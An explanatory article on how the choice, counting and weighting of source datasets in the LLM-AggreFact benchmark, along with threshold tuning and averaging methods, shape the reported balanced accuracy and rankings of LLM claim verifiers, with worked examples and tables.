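# How the mix of datasets in a benchmark shapes the measured accuracy of LLM fact-checkers

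## What a verifier does and what the main benchmark contains

An LLM fact-checker, or verifier, is a model that classifies a claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. Developers use verifiers to catch unsupported statements by large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which often write fluent sentences that their sources do not back. These errors matter most when a model works from a given text, such as when it summarises an article or answers a question using passages found by a search (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A single answer can contain dozens of facts to check, so a verifier has to be cheap to run as well as accurate.

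Researchers usually compare verifiers by their average score over a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark combines older datasets that different groups built for different purposes. Some contain news summaries, some contain answers from search engines, and one contains sentences from Wikipedia. The datasets also differ in the length of their texts and in the share of claims that fail, so a verifier's average depends partly on which datasets the benchmark includes. The more it depends on that selection, the less reliably it measures the verifier's general ability.

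### The task

*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small verifier of that name, illustrates the task with a short news item. The document reports that Apple's shares reached a record high, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion, after strong international sales beat Wall Street's forecasts. A claim that strong international sales drove the stock to a record is supported. A claim that the shares fell sharply is unsupported because the document contradicts it. A claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped drive the record is also unsupported, because the document does not mention the iPhone X or emerging markets. This last claim may well be true, and nothing in the document contradicts it.

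A verifier judges a claim only against the document it is given. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states the convention that a claim gets the label "unsupported" if it does not follow from the document, even if it is true in the world. This differs from what a newspaper's fact-checkers do. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 198 papers, reserves the name "fact checking" for the harder task in which a system receives only the claim and must find the evidence itself. A verifier starts after that search has ended and is not judged on its quality.

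Under this standard, a claim is also unsupported if any material part of it lacks backing. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), the paper that introduced LLM-AggreFact, gives an example from a broadcast interview about airline delays. The claim is that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are beyond their control, but experts disagree. It breaks into four smaller facts: airlines say this about weather, airlines say this about labour problems, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labour problems. In the interview, the expert concedes the point about weather and disputes only the one about labour. The third fact is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole claim unsupported, and a verifier can find this out only by combining remarks from different speakers.

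Zerong and colleagues reviewed 65 collections of claims and found that most have three labels, with separate ones for claims that the document refutes and claims on which it offers too little information. Seventeen have two labels, as does Tang and colleagues' benchmark. Tang and colleagues dropped the separate label for contradiction because contradictions are rare in their benchmark, so a claim that the document contradicts gets the same label as a claim with a detail it doesn't mention.

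### From verdicts to a score

Many verifiers give each pair of document and claim a score, often between 0 and 1, and use a threshold, normally 0.5, to turn the score into a label. In the usage example that Tang, Laban and Durrett publish with their code, the document is one sentence about students studying for final exams in the school library. The claim that the students are preparing for an examination scores 0.98, while the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.007.

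Comparing the labels with those of human annotators gives four counts. True positives (TP) are supported claims that the verifier calls supported, and false negatives (FN) are supported claims that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are unsupported claims that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are unsupported claims that it lets through. From these come the true positive rate, the true negative rate and their mean, balanced accuracy:

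$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{TNR}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, misleads when one label is common. In the benchmark's AggreFact-CNN dataset, 10% of the 558 test claims are unsupported, so a program that always answers "supported" is right about 90% of the time. On FactCheck-GPT, where 76% of the claims are unsupported, the same program is right about 24% of the time. Both figures reflect the mix of labels rather than skill. Balanced accuracy gives the program 50% on both datasets, because its TPR is 100% and its TNR is zero. A coin flip also earns 50% on average. Real models can also score about 50%. In the results that Bergeron and colleagues tabulate, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, scores between 49.7% and 50.9% on every dataset in the benchmark.

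Balancing the accuracy also makes the score noisier, because each claim with the rarer label counts for more. The AggreFact-CNN test set has about 56 unsupported claims and about 502 supported ones, and each group determines half of the balanced accuracy. One more mistake therefore lowers the score by about 0.9 percentage points if the claim is unsupported, but by only about 0.1 if it is supported.

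Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A TPR of 90% with a TNR of 60% gives 75%, and so does the reverse, but the difference matters a lot to users. As Do Rosario and Atef point out, rejecting a good claim leads to a retry or a hedge, whereas passing a bad one gives the user an error marked as verified.

The threshold also affects a verifier's score. Tang and colleagues leave it at the midpoint of each verifier's output range for every dataset, because they think a verifier should work on new material without further adjustment. When they tuned it for each dataset instead, their own best model gained only 0.4 points, but an older verifier called SummaC-CV rose from 62.1% to 71.3%. A verifier can therefore score low on the benchmark because its threshold is badly placed, even if it separates good claims from bad ones fairly well.

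### How LLM-AggreFact was assembled

Tang and colleagues built the first version in 2024 from ten datasets. They required that people had labelled every pair of document and claim, and that the claims occurred naturally, meaning that a model (or, in one dataset, a person) wrote them in the ordinary course of a task and nobody planted mistakes in them. They therefore left out HaluEval and SummEdits, two well-known collections containing errors that a model was instructed to make. They also left out FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, because its annotators could consult articles other than the ones later paired with the claims, so many of its labels look wrong when the claims are judged only against the paired document.

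Naturally occurring errors are the ones a deployed verifier will encounter, which is a strong argument for the rule. But the rule also limits control over the data. Zerong and colleagues note that builders who write their own claims can set the balance of labels, the complexity of the claims and the type of reasoning they require. LLM-AggreFact's compilers could set none of these, because they inherited whatever mistakes the original systems made, in whatever proportion the original teams had sampled them.

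Two of the ten datasets, AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum, consist of news summaries. Both come from AggreFact, a compilation of nine earlier datasets. Tang and colleagues kept only the summaries from the strongest summarisers of the time (BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which predate chatbots), because errors in those are harder to detect. Most claims in the benchmark are single sentences. However, Godbole and Jia (2025) point out in *Verify with Caution*, a re-examination of five verifiers, that each claim in AggreFact-CNN is a whole summary, averaging 3.2 sentences, because nobody had labelled the sentences individually.

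Another two datasets are based on dialogue. TofuEval contains summaries that LLMs wrote about a chosen topic in a transcript of either a media interview (MediaSum) or a city council meeting (MeetingBank). Linguists labelled each sentence of the summaries.

Three datasets consist of answers to questions. ClaimVerify takes sentences from four search engines that write their own answers, such as Bing Chat and Perplexity, and pairs each sentence with the pages cited for it. LFQA has long answers to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Language models wrote these answers from documents that a person or a retrieval system had found, or that the researchers had drawn at random. Some of the claims are presumably unsupported because a random document has little to do with the question. ExpertQA has answers from six systems to questions by specialists in 32 fields. Some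 of those systems answered from documents, while others answered without them and had the evidence added later.

In Reveal and FactCheck-GPT, the evidence was gathered after the claims were written. Reveal pairs single steps from an LLM's written reasoning with paragraphs from Wikipedia. FactCheck-GPT's builders split ChatGPT's answers into atomic facts, rewrote each fact to stand alone, and then looked for relevant documents. WiCE is the only dataset with human-written claims, and it pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite.

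The sentences often depend on their context, so a claim that begins with "she" or "this method" is hard to check alone. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite the claims of seven datasets so that each made sense by itself. This changed 11% of the claims in Reveal, but 47% in ExpertQA and 57% in LFQA. GPT-4's average score as a verifier still stayed at 75.3%. They attribute this to models guessing the missing context well, particularly when the document already makes clear what the sentence is about.

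### One label for several kinds of failure

The ten datasets originally used different labels. AggreFact, TofuEval and ClaimVerify already had two, which Tang and colleagues kept. The other five had finer scales, so they mapped the top grade of each to "supported" and every other grade to "unsupported". WiCE and LFQA distinguished supported, partially supported and not supported. Reveal used fully attributable, partially attributable and contradictory, while ExpertQA used complete, partial and incomplete. FactCheck-GPT used complete support, partial support, refutation and irrelevance.

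Merging the labels is consistent with the rule that a claim fails if any material part of it fails, and the datasets would be hard to combine otherwise. But it makes "unsupported" a mixed category, and the mixture changes from one dataset to the next. In WiCE, the label covers claims that a cited page mostly supports. In FactCheck-GPT, it also covers claims whose document is about something else. Rejecting an irrelevant document is presumably easier than finding the unsupported part of a mostly supported claim, but a verifier gets equal credit for both.

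### The datasets in figures

The table describes the test portion of each dataset. The first ten rows come from the appendix to Tang and colleagues' paper, with mean lengths in words. RAGTruth was added to the benchmark later, and its figures are estimates.

| Source dataset | Document and claim | Test claims | Document length | Claim length | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News article, whole summary | 558 | 563 | 58 | 10% |
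| AggreFact-XSum | News article, summary | 558 | 370 | 25 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Interview, summary sentence | 726 | 922 | 21 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Council meeting, summary sentence | 772 | 915 | 22 | 19% |
| WiCE | Cited web page, Wikipedia sentence | 358 | 1,683 | 28 | 69% |
| Reveal | Wikipedia paragraph, reasoning step | 1,710 | 103 | 11 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Cited web page, search engine's sentence | 1,088 | 1,841 | 22 | 27% |
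| FactCheck-GPT | Retrieved passage, atomic fact | 1,566 | 100 | 13 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Cited or retrieved text, answer sentence | 3,702 | 506 | 29 | 20% |
| LFQA | Retrieved or random text, answer sentence | 1,911 | 380 | 25 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | News, web passages or business data, answer sentence | about 16,000 | – | – | about 9% |

Documents in ClaimVerify are about 18 times as long as those in FactCheck-GPT, and the share of unsupported claims ranges from about a tenth to more than three quarters across the datasets. Reveal and FactCheck-GPT have the shortest documents, the shortest claims and the highest shares of unsupported claims. A verifier that does well on both may therefore be good at handling short texts, handling simple claims or detecting missing evidence, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

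A dataset may have a high share of unsupported claims because the model wrote them without the documents they are later checked against, so the share alone doesn't show that the model was unusually inaccurate. ChatGPT wrote the facts in FactCheck-GPT this way, and many of them may be true even though the passage found afterwards doesn't support them. The summarisers in AggreFact-CNN had the article to work from, and it supports nine in ten of their summaries.

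RAGTruth contains 18,000 responses from six LLMs. According to *LettuceDetect* (2025), which describes a detector trained on RAGTruth, the responses cover three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and turning structured data about businesses on the review site Yelp into prose. Human annotators marked the faulty text within each response, and the benchmark splits the responses into sentences. *LettuceDetect* gives a mean length of 801 tokens per example. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, so this figure is not directly comparable with word counts.

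If the benchmark's ten original datasets have kept their size, RAGTruth supplies roughly 16,000 test claims, more than those ten combined. Liyan Tang's collection page on the hosting site Hugging Face, *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact*, lists 59,700 pairs for the whole benchmark. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports 30,400 in the development portion, which is set aside for building and adjusting verifiers. That leaves about 29,300 for testing, of which the ten original datasets account for 12,949.

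The 9% is less reliable because it comes from Do Rosario and Atef's development sample, which had 45 claims from each dataset. Only 4 of the 45 RAGTruth claims were unsupported. For other datasets, the share of unsupported claims in this sample differs from the known share in the development set by as much as eleven points (60% instead of 49% for AggreFact-XSum). RAGTruth probably has one of the lowest shares of unsupported claims, but the exact figure is unreliable.

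### Why the number of datasets varies

Papers give the number of datasets in LLM-AggreFact as nine, ten, eleven or fourteen, usually without noting the difference. The original count is ten, which treats the two parts of AggreFact and the two parts of TofuEval as separate datasets. Adding RAGTruth makes eleven. Godbole and Jia get fourteen from the same data by splitting RAGTruth into its four subsets (two of news, one of questions and one of Yelp data), because their inputs and tasks differ so much.

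Papers that count nine datasets in LLM-AggreFact do so for at least two reasons. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, list nine, including RAGTruth, and treat AggreFact as a separate benchmark. Rao and Callison-Burch also count nine, but they include AggreFact-CNN. They started from twice as many development claims as the original ten datasets contain (15,080), so they cannot mean a smaller benchmark. They probably counted the two AggreFact datasets as one and the two TofuEval datasets as one, which reduces the count from eleven to nine.

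Average scores in the 2024 paper cover ten datasets, while those on the later leaderboard cover eleven, so the two are not directly comparable. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, averages 74.1% in the paper and 74.8% in the leaderboard results that Bergeron and colleagues reproduce. Its scores on the ten shared datasets are identical, and the whole difference comes from adding RAGTruth, on which it scores 81.8%.

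### MiniCheck and the public leaderboard

MiniCheck is a family of small specialised verifiers that Tang and colleagues released with the benchmark. They trained the models largely on synthetic examples, designed so that a correct verdict requires checking several facts against several sentences. The best of the original models, MiniCheck-FT5, averaged 74.7% on the ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running it on the test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

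A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, ranks first on *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the public ranking that LLM-AggreFact's makers maintain. Bespoke Labs trained the model on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger open model. In December 2025, the leaderboard covered eleven datasets and still listed Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, as new entries, so it is a poor guide to the best verifier now available. Bergeron and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, on the benchmark with their own prompt and got 77.6%, slightly above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 77.4%. Do Rosario and Atef report 73.8% for the much more recent GPT-6 Astra, but that figure comes from their sample of 495 development claims and has a margin of about five points either way, so it cannot be compared with the leaderboard's figures.

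The leaderboard appears to give a score for each dataset as well as the average. Bergeron and colleagues credit it as the source of most of their results, which have eleven columns of balanced accuracy for every model. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores range from 59.2% on ExpertQA to 88.0% on Reveal. The columns don't include TPR or TNR. Godbole and Jia obtained those by running the verifiers themselves, and they urge developers to publish both.

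## How an average over datasets is computed and what it can hide

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard scores a verifier on 29,320 test claims by computing its balanced accuracy on each of the eleven source datasets and averaging the eleven results. Other ways of combining the same verdicts can give a score more than 15 points higher, or reverse the order of two verifiers. The leaderboard's method prevents the worst of these distortions, but the score still depends on which datasets the benchmark contains.

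### Three ways to combine the same verdicts

The leaderboard's figure is a macro average, in which every dataset counts equally, however many claims it has. A pooled score ignores the boundaries between datasets: it throws all the claims together and computes balanced accuracy once. Raw accuracy is plain accuracy over all the claims. For $K$ datasets with $N$ claims in total, and with the subscript $d$ marking the counts for one dataset:

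$$\text{macro}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\frac{\text{TPR}_d+\text{TNR}_d}{2}$$

$$\text{pooled}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_d TP_d}{\sum_d (TP_d+FN_d)}+\frac{\sum_d TN_d}{\sum_d (TN_d+FP_d)}\right)\qquad \text{raw}=\frac{\sum_d (TP_d+TN_d)}{N}$$

Suppose a benchmark consists of two datasets with 100 claims each. Dataset X has 90 supported and 10 unsupported claims, roughly the proportions in AggreFact-CNN. Dataset Y has 20 supported and 80 unsupported claims, roughly the proportions in FactCheck-GPT. A verifier correctly labels 90% of the supported claims in X but only 40% of the unsupported ones. In Y, it correctly labels 50% of the supported claims and 90% of the unsupported ones.

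| | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset X | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Dataset Y | 10 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 50% | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| X and Y pooled | 91 of 110 | 76 of 90 | 82.7% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

The macro average is 67.5%, halfway between the verifier's balanced accuracies of 65% and 70% on the two datasets. The pooled score is 83.6%, well above both. It is higher because most of the supported claims (90 of 110) come from X, where the verifier is good at passing them, and most of the unsupported claims (80 of 90) come from Y, where it is good at catching them. Its low TNR on X and low TPR on Y are measured on only 30 claims in total, so they hardly affect the pooled rates.

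Pooling can also distort the score downward. If we swapped the verifier's rates on X and Y, the macro average would still be 67.5%, but the pooled score would drop to 51.4%, below the score on either dataset. Prati (2026) makes the same point about pooling over classes in *aggmetrics*, a paper on software for combining performance measures. Pooled balanced accuracy can fall outside the range of the scores on its parts, and when it does, no weighted average of those scores can reproduce it.

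Pooling is still reasonable for some questions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and other applied researchers, explains that pooled figures describe performance on a randomly drawn observation, whereas an average with equal weights describes performance on a randomly drawn group. For a verifier, the observation is a claim and the group is a dataset. Few users will encounter claims in the proportions found in LLM-AggreFact, so a randomly drawn claim is a less natural target here than a randomly drawn patient would be in a survey.

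### Scoring well without checking any claim

In the extreme case, a program answers "supported" to every claim in X and "unsupported" to every claim in Y. It gets all 90 supported claims in X and all 80 unsupported claims in Y right, so its pooled TPR is 90 out of 110 and its pooled TNR is 80 out of 90, which gives a pooled score of 85.4%. This is higher than the pooled score of the verifier in the table, although the program has only recognised which dataset each claim came from. Recognising the dataset may not be hard, since a 100-word document from Wikipedia looks very different from a full news article. The macro average makes this failure clear, because giving the same answer to every claim in a dataset scores 50% on that dataset.

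The same effect appears in real data. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial verifier that combines the answers of up to three models, and reports its TPR and TNR on every dataset in the benchmark. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the verifier, but they have released its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score. The paper also reports the same rates for one of the three models used alone, called Reader A. Its counts replace the earlier estimates for RAGTruth, which has 16,371 test claims, 7.8% of them unsupported. The results of combining these figures in the three ways are below, with those of a program that always answers with each dataset's more common label for comparison.

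| | Macro average | Pooled score | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Reader A alone | 77.9% | 81.9% | 86.3% |
| Each dataset's more common label | 50.0% | 69.2% | 84.2% |

GauntletScore has lower raw accuracy than both Reader A and the program that checks nothing. The main reason is RAGTruth, whose 15,102 supported claims make up just over half of the test set. Reader A passes about 1,180 more of these claims than GauntletScore, which accounts for nearly all of its lead in correct verdicts. Raw accuracy on this benchmark therefore depends mostly on how readily a checker passes RAGTruth claims.

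A wide gap between the macro average and the pooled score is a warning sign. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for LLMs, reports both because its sources range from all attacks to none. In the table above, the gap is 3 points for GauntletScore, 4 for Reader A and 19 for the program. But a gap does not prove that a verifier relies on recognising datasets. The verifier in the example might read every document carefully and still score 40% on the unsupported claims in X, because the only error is one wrong detail in a long summary, and 90% on those in Y, because the documents are about a different subject from the claims.

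### Equal weights and the choice of datasets

The macro average gives WiCE, a dataset with 358 claims, the same weight as one with 16,371, so individual claims carry very unequal weights. A mistake on one of AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported claims lowers the average as much as mistakes on 265 of RAGTruth's supported claims. GauntletScore catches 33 of the 57 and Reader A catches 21. That difference of twelve claims, out of more than 29,000, adds almost a full point to GauntletScore's average, and its lead over Reader A is 1.66 points. Hobbs and Hinson report that the lead shrinks to 0.90 points without AggreFact-CNN.

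Leaving out datasets can also change which verifier ranks first. The 2024 results in *MiniCheck*, where GPT-4 narrowly beats MiniCheck-FT5, are an example. Both models are now old, but the paper gives a score for each dataset, so the effect is easy to follow.

| Datasets in the average | MiniCheck-FT5 | GPT-4 | MiniCheck-FT5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74.7% | 75.3% | −0.6 |
| Without WiCE and FactCheck-GPT | 75.0% | 74.0% | +1.0 |
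| Without ClaimVerify and AggreFact-CNN | 75.3% | 77.3% | −2.0 |

These are the two most extreme results among the 45 ways to leave out two datasets. MiniCheck-FT5 leads in ten of the 45, though by less than 0.1 points in two of them. The order changes this easily because the small overall difference comes from large differences that nearly cancel out. For instance, GPT-4 is 8.2 points better on WiCE, and MiniCheck-FT5 is 7.0 points better on ClaimVerify. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of how benchmark composition affects LLM rankings, measures such differences with a "profile gap", the mean absolute difference between two models across categories. Across the ten datasets, the profile gap is about 3.5 points, or six times the difference between the averages.

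The ranking at the top of the current leaderboard is just as sensitive to the choice of datasets. By mid-November 2026, newer models had overtaken Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and nimble-v4-max, also from Bespoke Labs, had the highest published average at 79.45%. GauntletScore's 79.51% is 0.06 points higher, but without AggreFact-CNN in the benchmark, nimble-v4-max would lead by 0.8 points.

The average also depends on how datasets are counted. If the two parts of AggreFact count as one dataset and the two parts of TofuEval as another, nimble-v4-max is ahead by 0.2 points, with every verdict unchanged. Splitting RAGTruth into its four subsets, as Godbole and Jia do, would raise its weight in a macro average from 9% to 29%.

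In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) work out how to prevent this kind of accident. They argue that adding a near-copy of a task to a benchmark should hardly affect the result, so similar tasks should share their weight while unrelated tasks keep theirs. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested a rule of this kind on developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations. When they added exact copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights but only 0.63 under their rule. The rule made almost no difference to how well the overall ranking predicted results on benchmarks held back from the calculation, so it protects against duplicates but does not make the average a better measure of general ability.

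Giving similar datasets a shared weight still requires deciding which datasets are similar. The two parts of AggreFact evidently do not measure the same skill, although they seem obvious candidates for a shared weight because both contain news summaries from the same compilation. GauntletScore beats nimble-v4-max by about 9 points on AggreFact-CNN and loses to it by almost 4 on AggreFact-XSum.

However the datasets are weighted, the average still depends on which ones the benchmark includes, because only those can be given a weight. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for detecting unsupported or false statements by LLMs, Belikova and Rykov (2026) conclude that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They consider scores from two benchmarks comparable only if the benchmarks are sufficiently alike in features such as their cases, labels and metrics.

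### Tuning the threshold for each dataset

The threshold that turns a verifier's score into a label can also make the result depend on the dataset. Suppose a verifier gives supported claims in one dataset scores of about 0.4 and unsupported claims scores of about 0.2. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it rejects every claim and its balanced accuracy is 50%, but at a threshold of 0.3 it is nearly perfect. To tune the threshold for a dataset, a developer finds the value that gives the highest balanced accuracy on its development claims, then applies that value to its test claims.

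When Tang and colleagues tuned SummaC-CV's threshold, it gained nine points and overtook three other older verifiers that had been 3 to 6 points ahead. The gains were very uneven across datasets. SummaC-CV rose from 53.4% to 74.3% on FactCheck-GPT and from 67.7% to 87.3% on Reveal, but only from 70.9% to 71.3% on ClaimVerify. Its scores apparently separated good claims from bad ones in all three datasets, but at a different level in each, and a threshold of 0.5 happened to suit ClaimVerify.

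The higher, tuned score is a fair guide for a company that checks one kind of text and has a few hundred labelled examples, because it can tune its threshold in the same way. The LLM-AggreFact paper recommends exploring this in practice. The untuned score is a better guide for a verifier that must check whatever kind of text it receives.

Newer models often gain little from tuning the threshold. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation verifiers, switching from a threshold of 0.5 to the best one added less than 0.35 points for seven of eight models. Their confidence scores cluster at a few values, so moving the threshold changes few verdicts. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 8.2 points on F1 (a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms), but its false alarm rate rose to as much as 34%.

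The metric used to tune the threshold also matters. On dataset X, the example verifier has a raw accuracy of 85%, while passing every claim would score 90%. A developer who tuned the threshold for raw accuracy could therefore improve the score on X by passing every claim, which amounts to not using the verifier. Tuning for balanced accuracy would discourage this, because passing every claim would lower the score on X from 65% to 50%.

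### Reweighting the rates to a particular use

Balanced accuracy treats supported and unsupported claims as equally common, which is seldom true in practice. If a share $p$ of a user's claims is unsupported, the share of verdicts that the user can expect to be right is:

$$\text{expected accuracy}=(1-p)\times\text{TPR}+p\times\text{TNR}$$

Balanced accuracy is the special case $p=0.5$. According to Hobbs and Hinson, GauntletScore has a mean TPR of 81.9% and a mean TNR of 77.2% over the eleven datasets, while Reader A has 89.1% and 66.6%. If 10% of a user's claims are unsupported, the expected accuracy is about 81% for GauntletScore and 87% for Reader A. GauntletScore has the higher expected accuracy only when more than about 40% of the claims are unsupported.

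Expected accuracy, however, weights both kinds of mistake equally, and passing an unsupported claim is often worse than rejecting a supported one. Counting the mistakes separately is more informative. The next table does this for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, using the mean rates and the rates from two individual datasets.

| Rates taken from | Good claims rejected: GauntletScore | Good claims rejected: Reader A | Unsupported claims passed: GauntletScore | Unsupported claims passed: Reader A | Extra good claims rejected per extra error caught |
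|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 45 | 23 | 42 | 63 | 1.0 |
| Mean of eleven datasets | 163 | 98 | 23 | 33 | 6.1 |
| WiCE | 259 | 105 | 7 | 17 | 16.5 |

The last column shows the drawback of choosing the stricter verifier. At the mean rates, GauntletScore catches about 11 more errors than Reader A but rejects about 65 more good claims, or 6.1 for each additional error caught. It is the better choice if passing an unsupported claim does more than 6.1 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

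Catching one more error means wrongly rejecting only one good claim when the claims are like those in AggreFact-CNN, but more than 16 when they are like those in WiCE. A publisher checking news summaries and an editor checking Wikipedia citations could therefore reasonably choose different verifiers, even if both expected 10% of their claims to be unsupported and minded each kind of mistake equally. A user with several kinds of claims can combine the rows in proportion to their own mix. For example, with three news summaries to every Wikipedia sentence, the figure is about three good claims rejected per extra error caught.

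This calculation corrects for the share of unsupported claims, because TPR and TNR do not depend on how common each label is. Both rates do vary with the kind of claim, however, so the calculation assumes that the claims are as hard to judge as those in the chosen dataset. If a company's summaries contain subtler errors than the 57 in AggreFact-CNN, its verifier will miss more of them than the table predicts. Even if the match were perfect, 57 claims would be a small sample on which to base a purchase.

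### The case for a single average

Researchers still have good reasons to rank verifiers by one number. A fixed average allows comparisons across papers. Bergeron and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for their own verifier because earlier work on the benchmark had used it. The practice is also common elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) sums up its FACTS tests of factual accuracy in a single score, the average over four benchmarks.

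Averaging over a fixed set of datasets also stops authors from choosing the ones that favour their method. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two standard classification methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting is better on average over 66 datasets, but someone who reports only the five most favourable to logistic regression can make logistic regression look better. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes a deliberately worthless idea look very good by reporting twenty chosen datasets from a large collection of time series. It adds that readers usually cannot tell whether authors chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

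Averaging also reduces noise. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's macro average runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, about one point either way, while the interval for its score on AggreFact-CNN runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. Comparing verifiers on each dataset separately will therefore turn up many chance differences. The pooled score is less noisy than the macro average because pooling does not give the smallest datasets extra weight. A rough calculation puts the margin for GauntletScore's pooled score at about half a point. AggreFact-CNN alone accounts for about a third of the sampling variance in the macro average.

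A single average is easiest to defend when the separate datasets add little information to it. *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) looked for small sets of datasets that could represent complete benchmarks of general ability. One of 16 datasets was enough to represent HELM and keep the models in the same order, and one of 58 was enough for MMLU, but BigBenchLite needed 21 of 74. The reversals between MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4, and between GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max, suggest that LLM-AggreFact is not like HELM or MMLU for close competitors, so the choice of datasets can affect which of them ranks higher.

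Most of these arguments support publishing a fixed average, but none is a reason to publish only the average. Reporting all eleven datasets next to the average leaves no more room for cherry-picking than reporting the average alone. Intervals can show which differences on single datasets are too small to interpret. They are needed for the average too, because the top five published systems lie within one point of each other and the leaderboard gives no intervals. An interval accounts only for chance in which claims ended up in each dataset, not for the choice of datasets. Removing AggreFact-CNN shifts the comparison between GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max by 0.9 points, nearly as much as the margin of error on GauntletScore's average.

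Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, argue that a list of scores doesn't directly show whether the average represents them, and that long lists are awkward to compare. They propose reporting another number alongside the average, an entropy-based measure called Harmony that runs from 0 to 1. Harmony is high when a model performs about equally well on all parts of a benchmark and low when its scores on some parts are far from the average. They calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and then removed questions from over-represented groups. Accuracy changed significantly on the benchmarks with low Harmony and stayed fairly stable on the others.

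Harmony could flag an average that needs a closer look, but it cannot replace the list of scores for each part. Its formula measures each part's distance from the average relative to the typical spread between the parts, so it barely reflects how large the differences are. A benchmark with two equally large parts gets the maximum harmony of 1 whether a model scores 65% and 70% on them or 20% and 90%.

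## What reasoning traces show about each dataset

The choice of datasets matters most if the datasets require different kinds of checking. To find out whether they do, Rao and Callison-Burch had a model write out its reasoning for every claim in the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, then compared the traces across datasets. Most of the reasoning consists of matching the claim to a passage in the document, but the mix of reasoning types differs greatly between datasets. In AggreFact-CNN, about half of the cases involve combining several pieces of evidence, and missing evidence is the deciding issue in fewer than 1%. In FactCheck-GPT, missing evidence is the deciding issue in more than 70% of cases.

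The gap between 1% and 70% is too large to be noise, but it may not come from differences in the reasoning the claims require. Long claims and unsupported claims tend to produce particular kinds of trace, and the datasets differ widely in claim length and in the share of claims that are unsupported. The study's overall figures also depend heavily on RAGTruth, which supplies about half of the claims.

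### How the study worked

The traces come from GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. Rao and Callison-Burch gave it 30,400 document-claim pairs and asked it to reason step by step before answering yes or no. They discarded every trace whose answer differed from the human label, which left about 24,100. They also checked 100 traces by hand.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, use the same traces to train a small verifier. They print the full prompt, which instructs the model to use only facts from the document and to describe its thinking in a "clear, but short" way, with each sentence on a new line. They decided against DeepSeek R1 because its much longer traces would have been too long to analyse systematically. The traces are therefore brief explanations in a fixed format, and a different prompt or model might have produced a different mix of steps.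 Rao and Callison-Burch list the reliance on a single model among their study's limitations.

Annotators read 1,000 traces drawn from all the datasets and noted the main strategy behind each verdict. They merged overlapping categories as they went and ended up with six verification strategies.

| Strategy | What the model does in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | Quotes or paraphrases a passage that explicitly supports or contradicts the claim | A claim about cleaning before a medical procedure appears word for word in the document |
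| Absence of evidence | Notes that the document lacks the necessary information | The document explains how to measure a star's temperature, but not how the temperature depends on the star's mass |
| Synthesis | Combines information from several places | Separate complaints about a restaurant's dishes together support the claim that customers find the food poor |
| Nuance and implication | Infers something that the document suggests but does not state | A reviewer's praise for the shrimp implies that it is fresh |
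| Scope mismatch | Finds that the claim is broader or narrower than the document, or adds something to it | The document covers the conservation of energy, but the claim also mentions the conservation of mass |
| Step-by-step checking | Works through a procedure or sequence | The model checks each ingredient in a cooking instruction |

These categories overlap. The trace in the scope mismatch example could also count as absence of evidence, because the document does not mention the conservation of mass. In the cooking example, the model quotes a sentence from the recipe that is almost identical to the claim, which looks like direct matching.

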